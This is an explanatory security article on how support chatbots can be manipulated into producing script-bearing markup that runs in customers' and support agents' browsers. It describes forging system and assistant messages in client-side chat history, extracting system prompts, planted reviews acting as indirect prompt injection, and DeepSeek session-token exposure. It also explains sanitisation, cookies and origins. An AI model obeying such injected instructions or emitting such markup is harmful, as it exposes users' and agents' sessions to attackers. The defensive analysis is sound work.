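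The eight plugins undermine this because they leave conversation history in the visitor's browser and don't check whether anyone has changed it. An attacker can therefore edit the history before sending it. Seven of the plugins accept forged messages in both the system and the assistant role, and the eighth only in the assistant role. The model then receives what appears to be an instruction from the developer, or an earlier answer in which it had already agreed to help. Together, the plugins ran on about 8,000 of the websites.

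Larkfield's vendor keeps the history on its own server, so this particular trick would fail there.

The researchers tried the attack on 300 randomly chosen live chatbots that used the most popular plugin, to get each to reveal its system prompt. Asking for the prompt worked in 1% of cases, a forged system message in 56%, and a forged assistant message in 55%. At least one method worked on 219 of the 300 sites. Of the prompts they obtained, 97% included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's job.

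They also built a simulated shop chatbot from 35 product pages of a water-bottle company, and tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One task was to make the chatbot write a short Python program, which a shop assistant has no reason to do. They ran each combination ten times. The table gives the average share of attempts in which the chatbot wrote the program.

| The shop's instructions | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary customer message |
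|---|---|---|---|
| No strict limits | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Refuse unrelated tasks | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Refuse unrelated tasks and coding | 24% | 15% | 0% |

The first column of results covers only the five OpenAI models, since the others don't accept extra system messages mid-conversation. Kaya and colleagues put the advantage of forging at three- to eightfold.

The 10% average for ordinary messages is misleading because Gemini 2.0 Flash complied all ten times, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied once, and the other nine models never did. If an attacker could only type into the chat, success depended mostly on the model.

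The researchers did not measure XSS. They deliberately left out attacks that combine prompt injection with classic web flaws, and they never tested whether a page would run a chatbot's output. Writing Python is probably the closest task they tested to writing malicious markup, but those results could overstate or understate how often a chatbot would write such markup. Support chatbots already format their answers in HTML or Markdown, so a request for an image may seem less out of place than a request for a program. A script attached to the image may look more suspicious, though.

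They kept special characters out of their injected messages because some plugins alter these characters before the text reaches the model. This matters for XSS because HTML tags depend on such characters. On sites with those plugins, markup that a customer types might arrive damaged, while a description of it in plain words would arrive intact. The model could then write the markup from the description, which gives some support to the view that it adds something to the attack.

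The researchers left out large vendors such as Zendesk because they considered those vendors' systems more complex and "generally less prone" to these risks. That may be true, but the researchers did not test it.

The researchers reported the forgery problem in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the 8,000 sites, had moved the chat history to its server. The second most popular began to log a warning but still accepted forged messages. Its makers explained that some customers' workflows rely on modifying messages.

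Moving the history to a server may not be enough if the developer carelessly pastes the customer's text into a larger prompt. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested messages that imitate the markers separating one speaker's turn from the next. With markers styled as Markdown headings, the attack always succeeded against one of the four models and never against another. Converting HTML characters in the customer's text made no difference to these markers because they contain no angle brackets, and it helped mainly against markers that do. Encoding the model's input is therefore a poor substitute for encoding its output.

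### Planted reviews

To study indirect prompt injection, Kaya and colleagues looked at how chatbots get information about a shop's products. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from the website automatically, and they don't separate the shop's own descriptions from visitors' posts. Seven insert the collected text with the role "system", so a visitor's review gets the same authority as the developer's instructions.

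To estimate how common the exposure is, the researchers picked 100 online shops at random from those using the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers submit reviews or comments, and 36 showed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with specific details from the reviews, which shows that text written by strangers could reach the model. The researchers planted no text of their own, so they did not test whether the chatbots would have followed an injected instruction. The true number of exposed shops could well be higher than 13, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to talk about individual customers.

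In the simulated shop, researchers tested whether a planted comment could make the chatbot search for a rival brand and show the results to an innocent customer. With careful instructions and the retrieved text in the low-authority "tool" role, the attack still worked in roughly 5–10% of attempts. Less careful ways of inserting the text raised the success rate up to fivefold.

An indirect injection also lasts, because a single review posted by the attacker can affect the answer to anyone who asks about that product until someone removes the review. This would help with cookie theft, because the first person to see the harmful answer would be a real customer whose session could be stolen. Most of the affected plugins don't show site owners which texts the chatbot drew on, so an owner might see the strange answer and not know where it came from.

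### How often do current models refuse?

No one seems to have published how often support chatbots refuse requests for markup that contains a script. The models that Kaya and colleagues tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and more recent work measures related behaviour.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models in 5,200 runs on web pages containing planted instructions. Closed-source models, which only their makers can run, followed the instructions in 0.6% of cases, and small models in 4.2%. Some models warned about the planted instruction but still followed it. Across all models, the rate of following the instructions was 3.9% when the page arrived as plain text and 1.1% when it arrived as HTML. The higher rate for plain text is a concern for the plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study, whose collection tools mostly strip out the HTML and keep the plain text.

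Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found large differences between seven models in an experiment on a different attack, in which the model makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) is more relevant to markup. One of its tests checks whether an AI research agent will write Markdown image links when a document it reads contains instructions to do so. In one report that the researchers inspected, the agent had added a whole section for the links. This shows that a model may write the requested formatting, but such links carry no script, and one report isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

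I think that a good current model often ignores crude attempts, and that nobody outside the AI companies knows how often it would write this markup.

Even a low rate may not protect a support chat. An attacker can open new conversations for free, and needs only one harmful answer in a conversation that a support agent will later read. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 0.6%, a hundred attempts would give a 45% chance of at least one success:

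1 − (1 − 0.006)^100 ≈ 0.45

At 4.2% the chance would be almost 99%. These figures are illustrations, since the rates come from planted web pages and real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a message once may refuse it every time, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

A refusal rate also applies only to a particular model, and the site's developer may replace that model to reduce cost or increase speed without considering markup. At Genspark, the attacker could choose a more compliant model from the menu.

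## How a chatbot's answer becomes code in the browser

Displaying every answer as plain text would stop the attack at Larkfield, whatever the model wrote. Many chat widgets don't do this, because customers need more than plain text.

### Why answers contain markup

Suppose Ines asks how to return her kettle. A helpful answer might include numbered steps, a link to the returns form, a picture showing where to find the serial number, and a button that starts the return. In plain text, the steps could run together because browsers normally treat line breaks as spaces. Ines would also have to copy the form's address by hand.

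The model could return a button's label and an order number as data, and the widget's own code could draw the button, so the model wouldn't have to write markup for it. The vendor then decides which buttons can exist. This works well for buttons and product pictures, which come in a few fixed kinds. It is awkward for running text, where a link or a bold word can appear anywhere, so vendors often let the model write the formatting into the answer. Models also tend to use Markdown without being asked, which leaves stray asterisks in a widget that shows only plain text.

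### One answer displayed in different ways

Suppose the chatbot answers:

`The **steel** <b>kettle</b> works on induction.`

The asterisks are Markdown for bold type, and the tags around "kettle" are HTML for the same thing. The example mixes the two to show how the page treats each, though a real answer rarely would.

| How the page treats the answer | What Ines sees |
|---|---|
| As plain text | The `**steel** <b>kettle</b>` works on induction. |
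| As raw HTML | The `**steel**` **kettle** works on induction. |
| As Markdown, with HTML allowed | The **steel** **kettle** works on induction. |
| As Markdown, with HTML switched off | The **steel** `<b>kettle</b>` works on induction. |

When the widget inserts the answer as raw HTML, it passes the whole string to the browser's HTML parser, which turns markup into a page. The parser doesn't treat asterisks as markup, so they appear on the page as plain text.

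If the chatbot answers in Markdown, a converter replaces symbols such as asterisks with HTML tags, and the widget passes the result to the browser's HTML parser. Markdown was designed to let writers add HTML for anything the notation lacks, and some converters still pass that HTML through unless a developer disables this. A developer who chooses Markdown because it has no scripts may therefore leave the widget as exposed as it would be with raw HTML.

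Switching HTML off helps a lot, but it leaves the links. N45HT's *Hacking AI with Markdown* describes a second flaw in DeepSeek's chat, separate from the one with the encoded markup. The researchers asked the chatbot to render a Markdown link that had a short script where the web address should be. The page converted it into an ordinary HTML link with the script still inside, and the script ran when someone activated the link. (The test script only displayed the site's domain.)

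The link opened in a new tab, so modern browsers generally required a Ctrl-click to run the script, according to N45HT. Requiring a click would protect a support agent like Tom less than it might seem, because opening links from customers is part of his job. DeepSeek has since fixed the flaw by sanitising the Markdown.

### Encoding and sanitising

Output encoding replaces each character that has a special meaning in a given place with a code for that character. In the text of a web page, `<` becomes `&lt;` and `>` becomes `&gt;`. If Larkfield's page contains

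`&lt;b&gt;kettle&lt;/b&gt;`

Ines sees `<b>kettle</b>`, exactly as the model wrote it. Encoding loses nothing.

The characters that need encoding depend on where the text goes. Inside an HTML attribute, such as the description of an image, a quotation mark can end the attribute, so it needs encoding too. Inside a script, other characters need encoding. OWASP therefore recommends choosing the encoding based on where the output will be used, and guidance from the Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre lists HTML, Markdown and JavaScript as separate contexts.

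Encoding alone doesn't make a link address safe. The browser decodes the address before using it, so a correctly encoded script would still run. The widget also has to accept only a few kinds of address, such as web and email addresses.

Sanitisation removes everything from markup except the permitted parts. A good sanitiser parses the HTML into a tree of elements, much as a browser does, and drops every element, attribute and URL scheme that is not on a list of allowed ones. For a support chat, this list can be limited to paragraphs, bold type, lists, links and perhaps images. A list of forbidden items is riskier because its author has to think of everything dangerous, including features that browsers don't have yet.

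Encoding is right for anything that people should read as plain text, including customers' messages, names, email addresses and subject lines, and the chatbot's answers if they need no formatting. Sanitisation is for text that must keep its formatting. OWASP advises developers to encode model output before returning it to users, but if Larkfield encoded a whole HTML answer, Ines would see the code for the returns link instead of a link.

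The timing of the encoding also matters. Suppose Larkfield's vendor encodes answers before saving them, and the agent console encodes them again for display. Tom then sees codes like `&lt;` throughout the conversation. A developer might fix this by removing the console's encoding, but then the console is safe only if every program that saves conversations encodes them first. Encoding text only when a page displays it avoids this problem, because the page's safety doesn't depend on how the text was saved.

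### How markup runs code

An HTML script element contains either code or the address of a file with the code. Browsers don't run a script element that a page inserts through `innerHTML`, a common way for a widget to add a new answer. A tester who gets the chatbot to write a script element may therefore see nothing happen and conclude that the widget is safe. But if Tom's agent console includes the saved conversation in the HTML of a newly loaded page, the same element runs in his browser, even though it didn't run in Ines's.

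Event attributes are a second route, and the rule about script elements doesn't cover them. They attach code to an ordinary element, and the browser runs that code when something happens to the element, such as a click or a failure to load. Lena's broken image used this route, and its code ran without a click.

A third way for a chatbot's answer to become code is through a script in the address of a link, as at DeepSeek, or of a frame, which is a box that displays one page inside another. Frames load automatically, so a script in a frame's address can run without the click that a link needs.

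SVG, a format for drawings, can contain all three because an SVG file is markup. The browser runs no scripts in an SVG file that a page loads as an ordinary image, but the scripts can run if the page inserts the file's text into its own markup. A developer who thinks of SVG as just another image format could easily miss this difference.

Other software on a page can create more ways for a chatbot's answer to become code. Drupal's *htmLawed* (2026), a November advisory, describes a filter for user-submitted HTML that did not remove certain attributes used by HTMX. This library lets HTML attributes trigger server requests and insert the results into the page. Without it, a browser would ignore those attributes. A list of allowed attributes that is safe on one page can therefore be unsafe on another that loads more software.

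### Filters that disagree with the browser

A sanitiser predicts what a browser will do with text. When the prediction is wrong, the sanitiser lets through markup it should have removed.

Better Messages, a WordPress plugin for private messages, group chat and AI chatbots, had a flaw of this sort. The preview page in its tool for designing a live chat box took the text of an SVG icon from the page's own address. CryptoCat's *Better Messages Unauthenticated Reflected XSS in the Live Chat Builder Preview* traces the flaw to the plugin's sanitiser, which relied on regular expressions (patterns for finding particular sequences of characters in text). The sanitiser let through text that a browser could parse into a working event attribute.

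Wordfence's *Better Messages* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-18555, with a severity of 6.1 out of 10, in versions up to 2.15.22. The plugin's makers have fixed it. An attacker needed no account but had to get someone to open a prepared link. The attack didn't involve the chatbot, but the same sort of filter would be just as unreliable on a chatbot's answers.

Patterns do badly at this because a browser will make a page out of almost any text, repairing missing quotation marks, unclosed tags and odd spacing. It therefore accepts many more forms than a pattern's author thought of. Deleting the matches can even make things worse, since the text on either side joins up and may form a new tag.

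DeepChat, an open-source AI chat application, had a similar flaw that was closer to the attack on Tom. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-43900*, it used plain-text patterns to remove addresses containing scripts from SVG drawings before displaying them. But HTML lets a writer replace any letter with a numeric code, which the browser decodes before it uses the address. The filter checked the text without decoding it, so an address disguised with these codes could get through. The script ran when a victim interacted with the drawing.

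Sanitisers that parse HTML properly do better, though they can fail too. In October 2026 Gareth Heyes, a researcher at the web security company PortSwigger, tested eight popular SVG sanitisers and got past six of them (PortSwigger's *Scalable Vector Grief* (2026)). He then attacked fifteen popular HTML sanitisers, and some of those failed too. PortSwigger's *HyperText Mischief Language* (2026), published on December 2, calls HTML sanitisers "a much tougher nut to crack", probably because they are more widely used and get more attention.

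One of Heyes's attacks depended on a quirk in how Safari parses HTML, so a sanitiser that works for one browser can fail for another. A second attack used mutation, in which markup looks harmless when the sanitiser parses it but changes when the browser parses the cleaned result again. This attack relied on a new HTML feature, so a widget whose sanitiser was good two years ago may now be poorly protected if the vendor never updated it.

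Other software between the filter and the page can also change the outcome. Drupal's *htmLawed* (2026), a separate advisory with the same name and date, describes a way to bypass the filter with a malformed character. Only sites that use SQLite were affected, probably because other databases reject or alter the character before it reaches a page. Support conversations are also saved in a database, so a test that skips this step could give a different result from the one Tom gets.

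### Conversions after cleaning

A sanitiser can remove all the dangerous HTML from a text and still fail to protect the page if another program changes the text afterwards. Before conversion, the Markdown link at DeepSeek was a few words and some brackets, with no HTML for a sanitiser to remove. It became a dangerous link only when the converter ran. CryptoCat also lists a flaw in Gogs, a program for hosting source code, under a title that gives the cause as "Post-Sanitisation Markdown Conversion".

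Diagrams can cause the same problem. When someone asks for a diagram, chatbots often write it as text for Mermaid, a library that turns short descriptions into flowcharts and other diagrams. Intruder's *CVE-2026-23630* (2026) covers a flaw in Docmost, a wiki program that converted Mermaid text into SVG or HTML and inserted the result into the page without sanitising it. A diagram's text could override Mermaid's own security settings, so anyone who could write a diagram could include a script that ran for everyone who viewed the page. Docmost fixed this in version 0.24.0.

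The safe order is to convert the answer to HTML, sanitise the finished HTML, and insert it with no further changes. Developers can easily break this order later without touching the sanitiser. For example, if Larkfield's vendor added a feature that turned product codes in old answers into links, the new code would probably run after the sanitiser.

### Answers that arrive in pieces

Language models produce text a little at a time, and many widgets display it as it arrives. `<b>kettle</b>` might reach the widget as `<`, then `b>ket`, then `tle</b>`. A filter that checks each piece separately for complete opening tags finds none. The widget then joins the pieces, and the browser shows "kettle" in bold. A more dangerous element could get past the filter the same way.

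A widget could also display the answer unsanitised as it arrives and sanitise only the final version. By then, an image that failed to load could already have run its script. The saved answer would not contain that script.

The remedy is to convert and sanitise the whole answer so far each time a piece arrives. For an answer in 400 pieces, the widget then processes 1 + 2 + … + 400 = 80,200 pieces' worth of text instead of 400, so developers have a reason to look for shortcuts. For a short support answer, the extra work would barely slow a modern browser. None of the published cases described so far clearly depended on streaming, so this is a plausible way for a widget to fail rather than an observed one.

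### The display that nobody checked

A chatbot's answer may appear in more places than the widget and the agent console. At Larkfield, the same text could turn up in a list of recent conversations, a notification, a transcript that Ines receives by email and a file that a manager exports. Different teams may have written the code that displays it in each place. OWASP warns about model output in email templates, where missing encoding could expose recipients to attack if their email programs are vulnerable.

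The messaging app Telegram Desktop can save conversations as HTML files. A flaw allowed messages from bots to put JavaScript into these files, where it could read or alter the saved messages. Telegram fixed the flaw, but files saved before the fix remain affected, according to The Hacker News' *Telegram Desktop Flaw Lets Hidden JavaScript Exfiltrate Messages From HTML Exports* (2026).

Saved support conversations can pose the same problem. If Larkfield's vendor starts cleaning new answers before saving them, last month's harmful answer will still be in the database and will run when Tom opens it. If the vendor instead changes how the console displays answers, the old ones become safe too.

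Developers can also protect the message but forget the details shown with it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14154* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in Better Messages, in versions up to 2.10.2. The plugin did not properly sanitise or encode guests' display names, so someone without an account could store a script there that ran for anyone who opened the page. In a support chat, a visitor's name may appear beside every message and in the list of waiting conversations, so the script might run in a support agent's browser without the agent opening the chat.

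### OWASP's name for the problem

OWASP calls this group of flaws improper output handling. An application has such a flaw when it passes a model's output to another component without sufficiently checking, sanitising or otherwise handling it. That component can be a browser, but the category also covers database queries, file paths and system commands that a model writes and another program uses.

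OWASP separates this from the problem of people believing wrong answers. The accuracy of an answer about induction hobs doesn't determine whether it is safe to display, because even a true answer can come with a script.

The category has changed its name once and its rank twice:

| Edition of the list | Rank | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | Insecure Output Handling |
| 2025 | 5 | Improper Output Handling |
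| 2026 | 10 | Improper Output Handling |

OWASP's older entry, *LLM02*, gives the central browser example, in which a model writes JavaScript or Markdown that the browser then interprets. The 2025 entry repeats this example almost unchanged and adds more advice, including encoding outputs to suit each context and logging them.

OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Improper output handling fell further than any other entry, although its scope grew to include command-line terminals that interpret special codes in a model's output and programs that automatically fetch images or other outside resources named in an answer. These automatic fetches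 can leak data without any script. According to Respan (2026), the entry also covers insecure code written by AI coding assistants.

Invicti, which sells web security products, attributes the fall to other risks on the list becoming more urgent, not to this one shrinking. That seems reasonable, because the ranking only compares ten broad categories. It doesn't measure how many chat widgets run markup, so tenth place offers little reassurance to someone responsible for one.

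The renumbering can also cause mistakes, because "LLM05" in a security report means improper output handling under the 2025 edition but data and model poisoning under the 2026 edition.

### Is an instruction to answer in HTML the flaw?

The attack needs the model to write HTML, and many shops' system prompts probably request it with a line such as "format your answers in HTML".

Instructing the model to answer in HTML makes the attack somewhat easier, because a request for an HTML image then fits the model's instructions. An attacker who reads the instruction can also infer that the page probably renders HTML. Kaya and colleagues' tests on live chatbots showed that attackers can often read such instructions.

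But deleting the line wouldn't fix the page. The message to Lena asked for HTML itself, and an attacker could do the same at Larkfield. Adding "never write scripts" wouldn't fix it either, for the same reasons that refusals are unreliable in general. Respan says OWASP has long held that developers should never use a system prompt as a security control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what its outputs can reach.

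A sound sanitiser makes the instruction harmless. Intercom sends replies to other software as HTML by default, which is not a flaw in itself. But the developer of that software has to sanitise the replies before displaying them, and may skip that step by assuming that Intercom has already done so.

The instruction is better understood as a design choice that relies more heavily on the sanitiser. If Larkfield needs only bold type, lists and links, its vendor could ask for Markdown, switch off HTML in the converter, check link addresses and sanitise the result. A mistake in the sanitiser would then matter less, because the converter would already have turned any HTML tags in the answer into text.

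## Which sessions a script in the chat can reach

If a sanitiser lets a script through, the harm depends on where the page renders the chatbot's answer. The same script could reach a customer's shop login in one widget but only their chat history in another.

### Origins

An origin consists of a scheme, a host and a port. For Larkfield's shop these are https, `www.larkfield.example` and 443, the usual port for https. If another page differs in any of the three, the browser treats it as a different origin. In an example from W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a page loaded over unencrypted http can't read a page from the same host loaded over https.

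This restriction is called the same-origin policy, although W3C, a web standards body, says it isn't really a single policy, because the details vary between browser functions. The common aim is to let people visit an untrusted site without it interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

Browsers let content from one origin interact freely with other content from the same origin, as IETF's *The Web Origin Concept* explains. A script on Larkfield's kettle page can therefore read the page that lists Ines's orders.

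A script gets its origin from the page it runs in, not from the server that supplied the file. When Larkfield's page loads the vendor's chat script, that script runs with the shop's origin. If the script puts a chatbot's answer into the page without sanitising it, any code in the answer has the shop's origin too.

Pages with different origins can still send each other messages through the `postMessage` function, which chat widgets use a lot. MDN's *Window* documentation calls it a controlled way around the same-origin policy, because the receiving page decides what to do with the message.

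### Cookies follow different rules

Cookies don't respect origins. A server sets the limits of each cookie separately, by adding attributes after its value, as in this example from the current standard:

`Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly`

Larkfield's cookie has no `Domain` attribute, so the browser returns it only to the host that set it. If Larkfield's server added `Domain=larkfield.example`, the browser would also send the cookie to `help.larkfield.example` and every other subdomain, and scripts on those subdomains could read it. Setting `Domain` is therefore less restrictive than omitting it, as MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* notes, although a developer could easily assume the opposite.

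The Path attribute limits a cookie to some of the addresses on a host. If Larkfield set `Path=/account` on its login cookie, the browser would not attach it to requests for the kettle page. A script on the kettle page could still open the account page in a hidden frame and read the cookie there, because the two pages share an origin. Bingler and colleagues warn that servers can't rely on Path for security.

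The Secure attribute makes the browser send the cookie only over encrypted connections. That stops someone on the same wireless network from copying it, but doesn't protect it from a script in an https page, which runs after the browser has decrypted the page. Browsers also share cookies across all ports of a host, so Bingler and colleagues advise against running mutually distrusting services on different ports of one host if their cookies matter for security.

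SameSite controls whether the browser attaches the cookie to requests that start on other sites. A site is broader than an origin: `www.larkfield.example` and `help.larkfield.example` have different origins but belong to the same site. The attribute has three values:

- `Strict`: the browser attaches the cookie only to requests from the same site.
- `Lax`: the browser also attaches it when someone follows a link from another site. This is the default.
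- `None`: the browser attaches it to requests from anywhere, as long as the cookie is also marked Secure.

SameSite mainly protects against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile site makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. It does little against cross-site scripting, because the injected script already runs on the site where the visitor is logged in.

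With the remaining attribute, HttpOnly, the browser sends the cookie to the server as usual but leaves it out when a script reads the page's cookies. It is the only one of the five designed to stop a script from reading a cookie that belongs to its own page.

### Four places to render an answer

Suppose Larkfield's vendor serves its widget from `chat.vendor.example` and its agent console from `console.vendor.example`. The table shows what a script in the chatbot's answer could read if no cookie had HttpOnly.

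| Where the page renders the answer | Whose browser | Cookies in reach | Stored tokens in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly in the shop's page | Ines's | The shop's, including her login | Anything the shop or widget stores under the shop's origin |
| In a frame that inherits the shop's origin | Ines's | The same | The same |
| In a frame on the vendor's origin | Ines's | The widget's own, if the browser allows them there | Her chat session |
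| In the agent console, on a sister subdomain of the widget | Tom's | His console login, and any cookie shared across `vendor.example` | Anything stored by the console |

Widgets of the first kind draw the chat box into the shop's page. IBM's *Embedding the agent with web applications* tells customers to place its chat script in the body of their page, where the script looks for an element to attach to. If a customer's security policy allows only listed sources, Intercom asks the customer to allow scripts from three of its addresses. Intercom's code is therefore in the customer's page, but this instruction doesn't show whether the messages appear there or in a frame.

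A script in the shop's page can also read variables set by other scripts. Yellow.ai's *Chat widget FAQs* describe an authentication token that lets customers keep their chat history across devices. The sample code stores this token in a page variable, which cookie attributes can't protect. An attacker who copied the token could presumably load the customer's chat history on another device.

Other vendors put the widget in a frame. This keeps the shop's styles and scripts from disturbing the chat box, but it protects the shop's cookies only if the frame has a different origin from the shop's page. According to http.dev, a reference site on web protocols, a frame takes the origin of the page that created it if the frame is blank or if the page supplies its content as text. A script inside such a frame can read the surrounding page and its cookies.

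Libratech's *Security headers*, documentation for an embeddable AI assistant, states that the assistant's frame inherits the origin of the customer's site. The assistant prefixes the name of every item it puts in browser storage with `libra:`. This prevents clashes with the site's own items, but any script with the site's origin can still read the assistant's items.

Yellow.ai's frame seems to work in a similar way. Its *Chat widget events* page shows customers how to send the frame a message using `postMessage`, with the customer's own origin as the destination. Browsers deliver such a message only if the receiving frame has that origin, so the example works only if the frame has the same origin as the customer's page. I think it probably works, since customers would probably have complained if it didn't. If so, a script in a Yellow.ai chat could read the cookies of any shop that embeds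 it, except those marked HttpOnly.

Salesforce, another large seller of customer-service software, suggested in *Use an Iframe to Protect Embedded Service Chat on Your Website* (2020) that customers build a frame themselves by moving the chat to a separate page and embedding that page. The article presents this as a remedy for both script conflicts and security concerns. It should work well against conflicts. But if the customer puts the separate page on the same host as the shop, the easiest option, the frame has the shop's origin and provides no real barrier to a hostile script.

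A frame on the vendor's origin separates the chat from the shop's page. Genesys' *Does Messenger use third-party cookies?* describes a chat widget that runs in its own frame and stores its identifiers under the vendor's origin. If Larkfield used such a widget, a script in the answer could read Ines's chat session, but the browser would block it from accessing the shop's page, cookies and storage.

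The script also could not easily reach chats that Ines has had on other shops' websites through the same vendor. Browsers increasingly give a vendor's frame separate storage on each site that embeds it, as Google's *Storage Partitioning* describes. The widget's cookies also need `SameSite=None` to work in such a frame, and some browsers block even those by default.

Some products combine the first and third arrangements. According to Ada's *Security best practices*, Ada's loading script runs inside the customer's page and has that page's full access, while the part that runs the conversation does not. Ada also offers a version with only the frame for customers who don't allow outside scripts. The origin of the part that displays the conversation determines what a harmful answer can reach, while the loading script's origin matters if someone tampers with Ada's files.

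The strictest frame is a sandboxed one. Unless the developer adds a particular exception, the browser gives it an opaque origin, which matches no other origin, so a script inside it can't read cookies or storage at all. This also breaks widgets that need storage. In a forum thread about n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, someone had trouble embedding a chat page that ran in a sandboxed frame. A reply in *N8n Cloud* recommends the official chat widget instead, because it runs "in your page's own context". This was sensible advice for getting the chat to work, but it moved the chat from the safest arrangement to the least safe one, with no visible difference on the screen.

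### Tom's console and its neighbours

Isolating the widget protects Ines but not Tom, because a script in the stored answer runs with the console's origin when he opens the answer there. The script can read anything the console keeps in browser storage, and it can read his login cookie unless that cookie is marked HttpOnly. It can't read the shop's cookies, but a support agent's login is more useful to an attacker.

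A script on the sister subdomain may also be able to reach Tom's session. Suppose Tom opens a chat page at `chat.vendor.example` in a new tab to see what a customer sees, and a script runs there. The script can't read the console's pages or storage because the console has a different origin. But if the vendor set Tom's login cookie with `Domain=vendor.example`, for instance so that one login works for several of its products, the script can read that cookie, again unless it has HttpOnly.

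Pages on two subdomains can access each other's content if both set the `document.domain` property to the parent domain. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the HTML standard, now advises developers to avoid the property because it undermines the same-origin policy, which normally blocks this access.

A script on a sister subdomain can also write cookies. In an attack called session fixation, the attacker obtains a session identifier from the console's server, then has the script set it in Tom's browser as a cookie for all of `vendor.example`. If Tom logs in and the server keeps using that identifier, the attacker knows the identifier of a session that now has Tom's permissions. HttpOnly doesn't prevent this, because the script never needs to read a cookie.

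Servers can prevent it by issuing a new identifier at each login. They can also give the cookie a name that begins with `__Host-`. The browser then accepts the cookie only if it is Secure, applies to the whole host and has no Domain attribute, so the chat subdomain can't set one for the console. MDN lists a newer prefix, `__Host-Http-`, that also requires HttpOnly, so scripts can't create the cookie.

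According to its FAQs, Yellow.ai hosts full-page versions of customers' chatbots at `cloud.yellow.ai`, the same address where customers log in to its platform. If both use HTTPS on the default port, they share an origin. If an employee logged in to the platform opened a hosted chat, a script in that chat could then read any platform token in browser storage and any cookie without HttpOnly. The documentation doesn't cover how Yellow.ai sets its login cookie or where it keeps other tokens, so the script may not be able to steal a session in practice.

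Yellow.ai told Cybernews that the researchers had attacked only a demo on its website. The website and the platform have different origins, which supports the company's case. But they share the domain `yellow.ai`, so a script in the demo could reach a login cookie set for that whole domain. The public accounts don't establish whether the platform uses such a cookie.

### What HttpOnly stops

HttpOnly only stops scripts from reading the cookies marked with it, and OWASP reports that every actively maintained browser enforces this correctly. If Larkfield's vendor had set it on Tom's login cookie, the script in the answer would get a list of cookies without that cookie. The attack on Lena, as Cybernews described it, would fail at that point.

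But reading a cookie and sending it are separate, as Flavio Copes' *Protect session cookies* stresses. HttpOnly doesn't keep the browser from attaching the cookie to requests, including requests made by a hostile script:

1. The script in Tom's console asks the console's server for another customer's conversation.
2. Tom's browser attaches his cookie to the request.
3. The server finds a valid session with the right permissions and returns the conversation.
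4. The script reads the response, because it has the same origin as the console, and tries to send the contents to the attacker.

The script never reads the cookie's value. The browser automatically adds proof of Tom's login to a request, regardless of who originated it. Bingler and colleagues call this weakness ambient authority. An injected script in a bank's chatbot made authenticated requests in this way.

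Many sites require each request to include a second secret value, which the server places in its own pages, so that other sites can't forge requests. This requirement won't stop the script either, because the script can read the value from the console's page.

A script that uses Tom's session from inside the page is more limited than an attacker who has stolen his cookie. The script works only while the page is open, although it starts again whenever he reopens the conversation. The attacker also has to know which requests the console's server accepts, or keep the script connected and send it commands. Someone with a stolen cookie can open the console on their own computer and look around. HttpOnly therefore makes the attack harder and often shorter, and it is worth using because it takes only one word in a server's settings.

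The attacker may not need long, however. A script that changes the email address on Tom's account, or creates a new account if he has permission, could give the attacker access that lasts after Tom closes the tab.

HttpOnly protects only the copy of the token in the cookie. If the server also prints the token in the page or returns it in a response that scripts can read, an attacker can take it from there. Vendors also can't use HttpOnly on a cookie that their own script has to read, as with Intercom's widget.

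### DeepSeek and tokens outside the cookie

An application can keep its session token in `localStorage`, a store that each origin has in the browser, instead of in a cookie. Its own script then adds the token to every request. Other sites can't misuse the login through forged requests, because the browser no longer attaches the token automatically. However, the application's script has to be able to read the token, and browser storage has no equivalent of HttpOnly, so every other script with the same origin can read it too.

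In November 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found this arrangement in DeepSeek's chat. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes how, as a casual test, he asked the chatbot for a list of known cross-site scripting strings. One of them ran in the page as the answer appeared, though he hadn't typed any such string himself.

Running code in his own chat gained him nothing, so he searched the browser's cookies and storage for the data that kept a user logged in. He found that a single `localStorage` value, `userToken`, was enough to take over a session. He then used the encoded markup to build an attack that could reach someone else. He put the instruction in a text file that a victim might upload for analysis, and the code displayed the user's token and cookies on the screen.

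Rehberger deliberately left out the step that would send the token to an outside server. He could reasonably call that step easy to add, but his demonstration doesn't steal the token. It also involves no support agent and requires the victim to upload the attacker's file. It does clearly show that a script in a chatbot's answer could read a login token in browser storage, so setting HttpOnly on every cookie would have made no difference. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after exchanging a few messages with him about it.

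Genesys says browsers' restrictions on third-party cookies don't affect its support widget because the widget keeps identifiers in browser storage. As those restrictions spread, more vendors will probably do the same, and scripts will be able to read more chat sessions. If the widget runs in a frame on the vendor's origin, this mostly exposes one visitor's conversation. An attacker would gain much more from a console that stored Tom's login this way.

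A token's age may also matter. Items in `localStorage` have no expiry date, according to MDN's *Window* documentation, so a token can remain there long after the visitor has closed the page. The server determines whether the token still works.

### What a stolen session is worth

Using a copied session token from another browser is called replay. A 2023 theft from Okta, which sells login services to other companies, shows that replay works outside demonstrations, although the attack involved no chatbot or injected script. The intruder got into Okta's customer support system through a service account, a login meant for software, whose password an Okta employee had saved in a personal Google account. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Bradbury (2023), then Okta's chief security officer, considers it most likely that someone had compromised that Google account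 or the employee's personal device.

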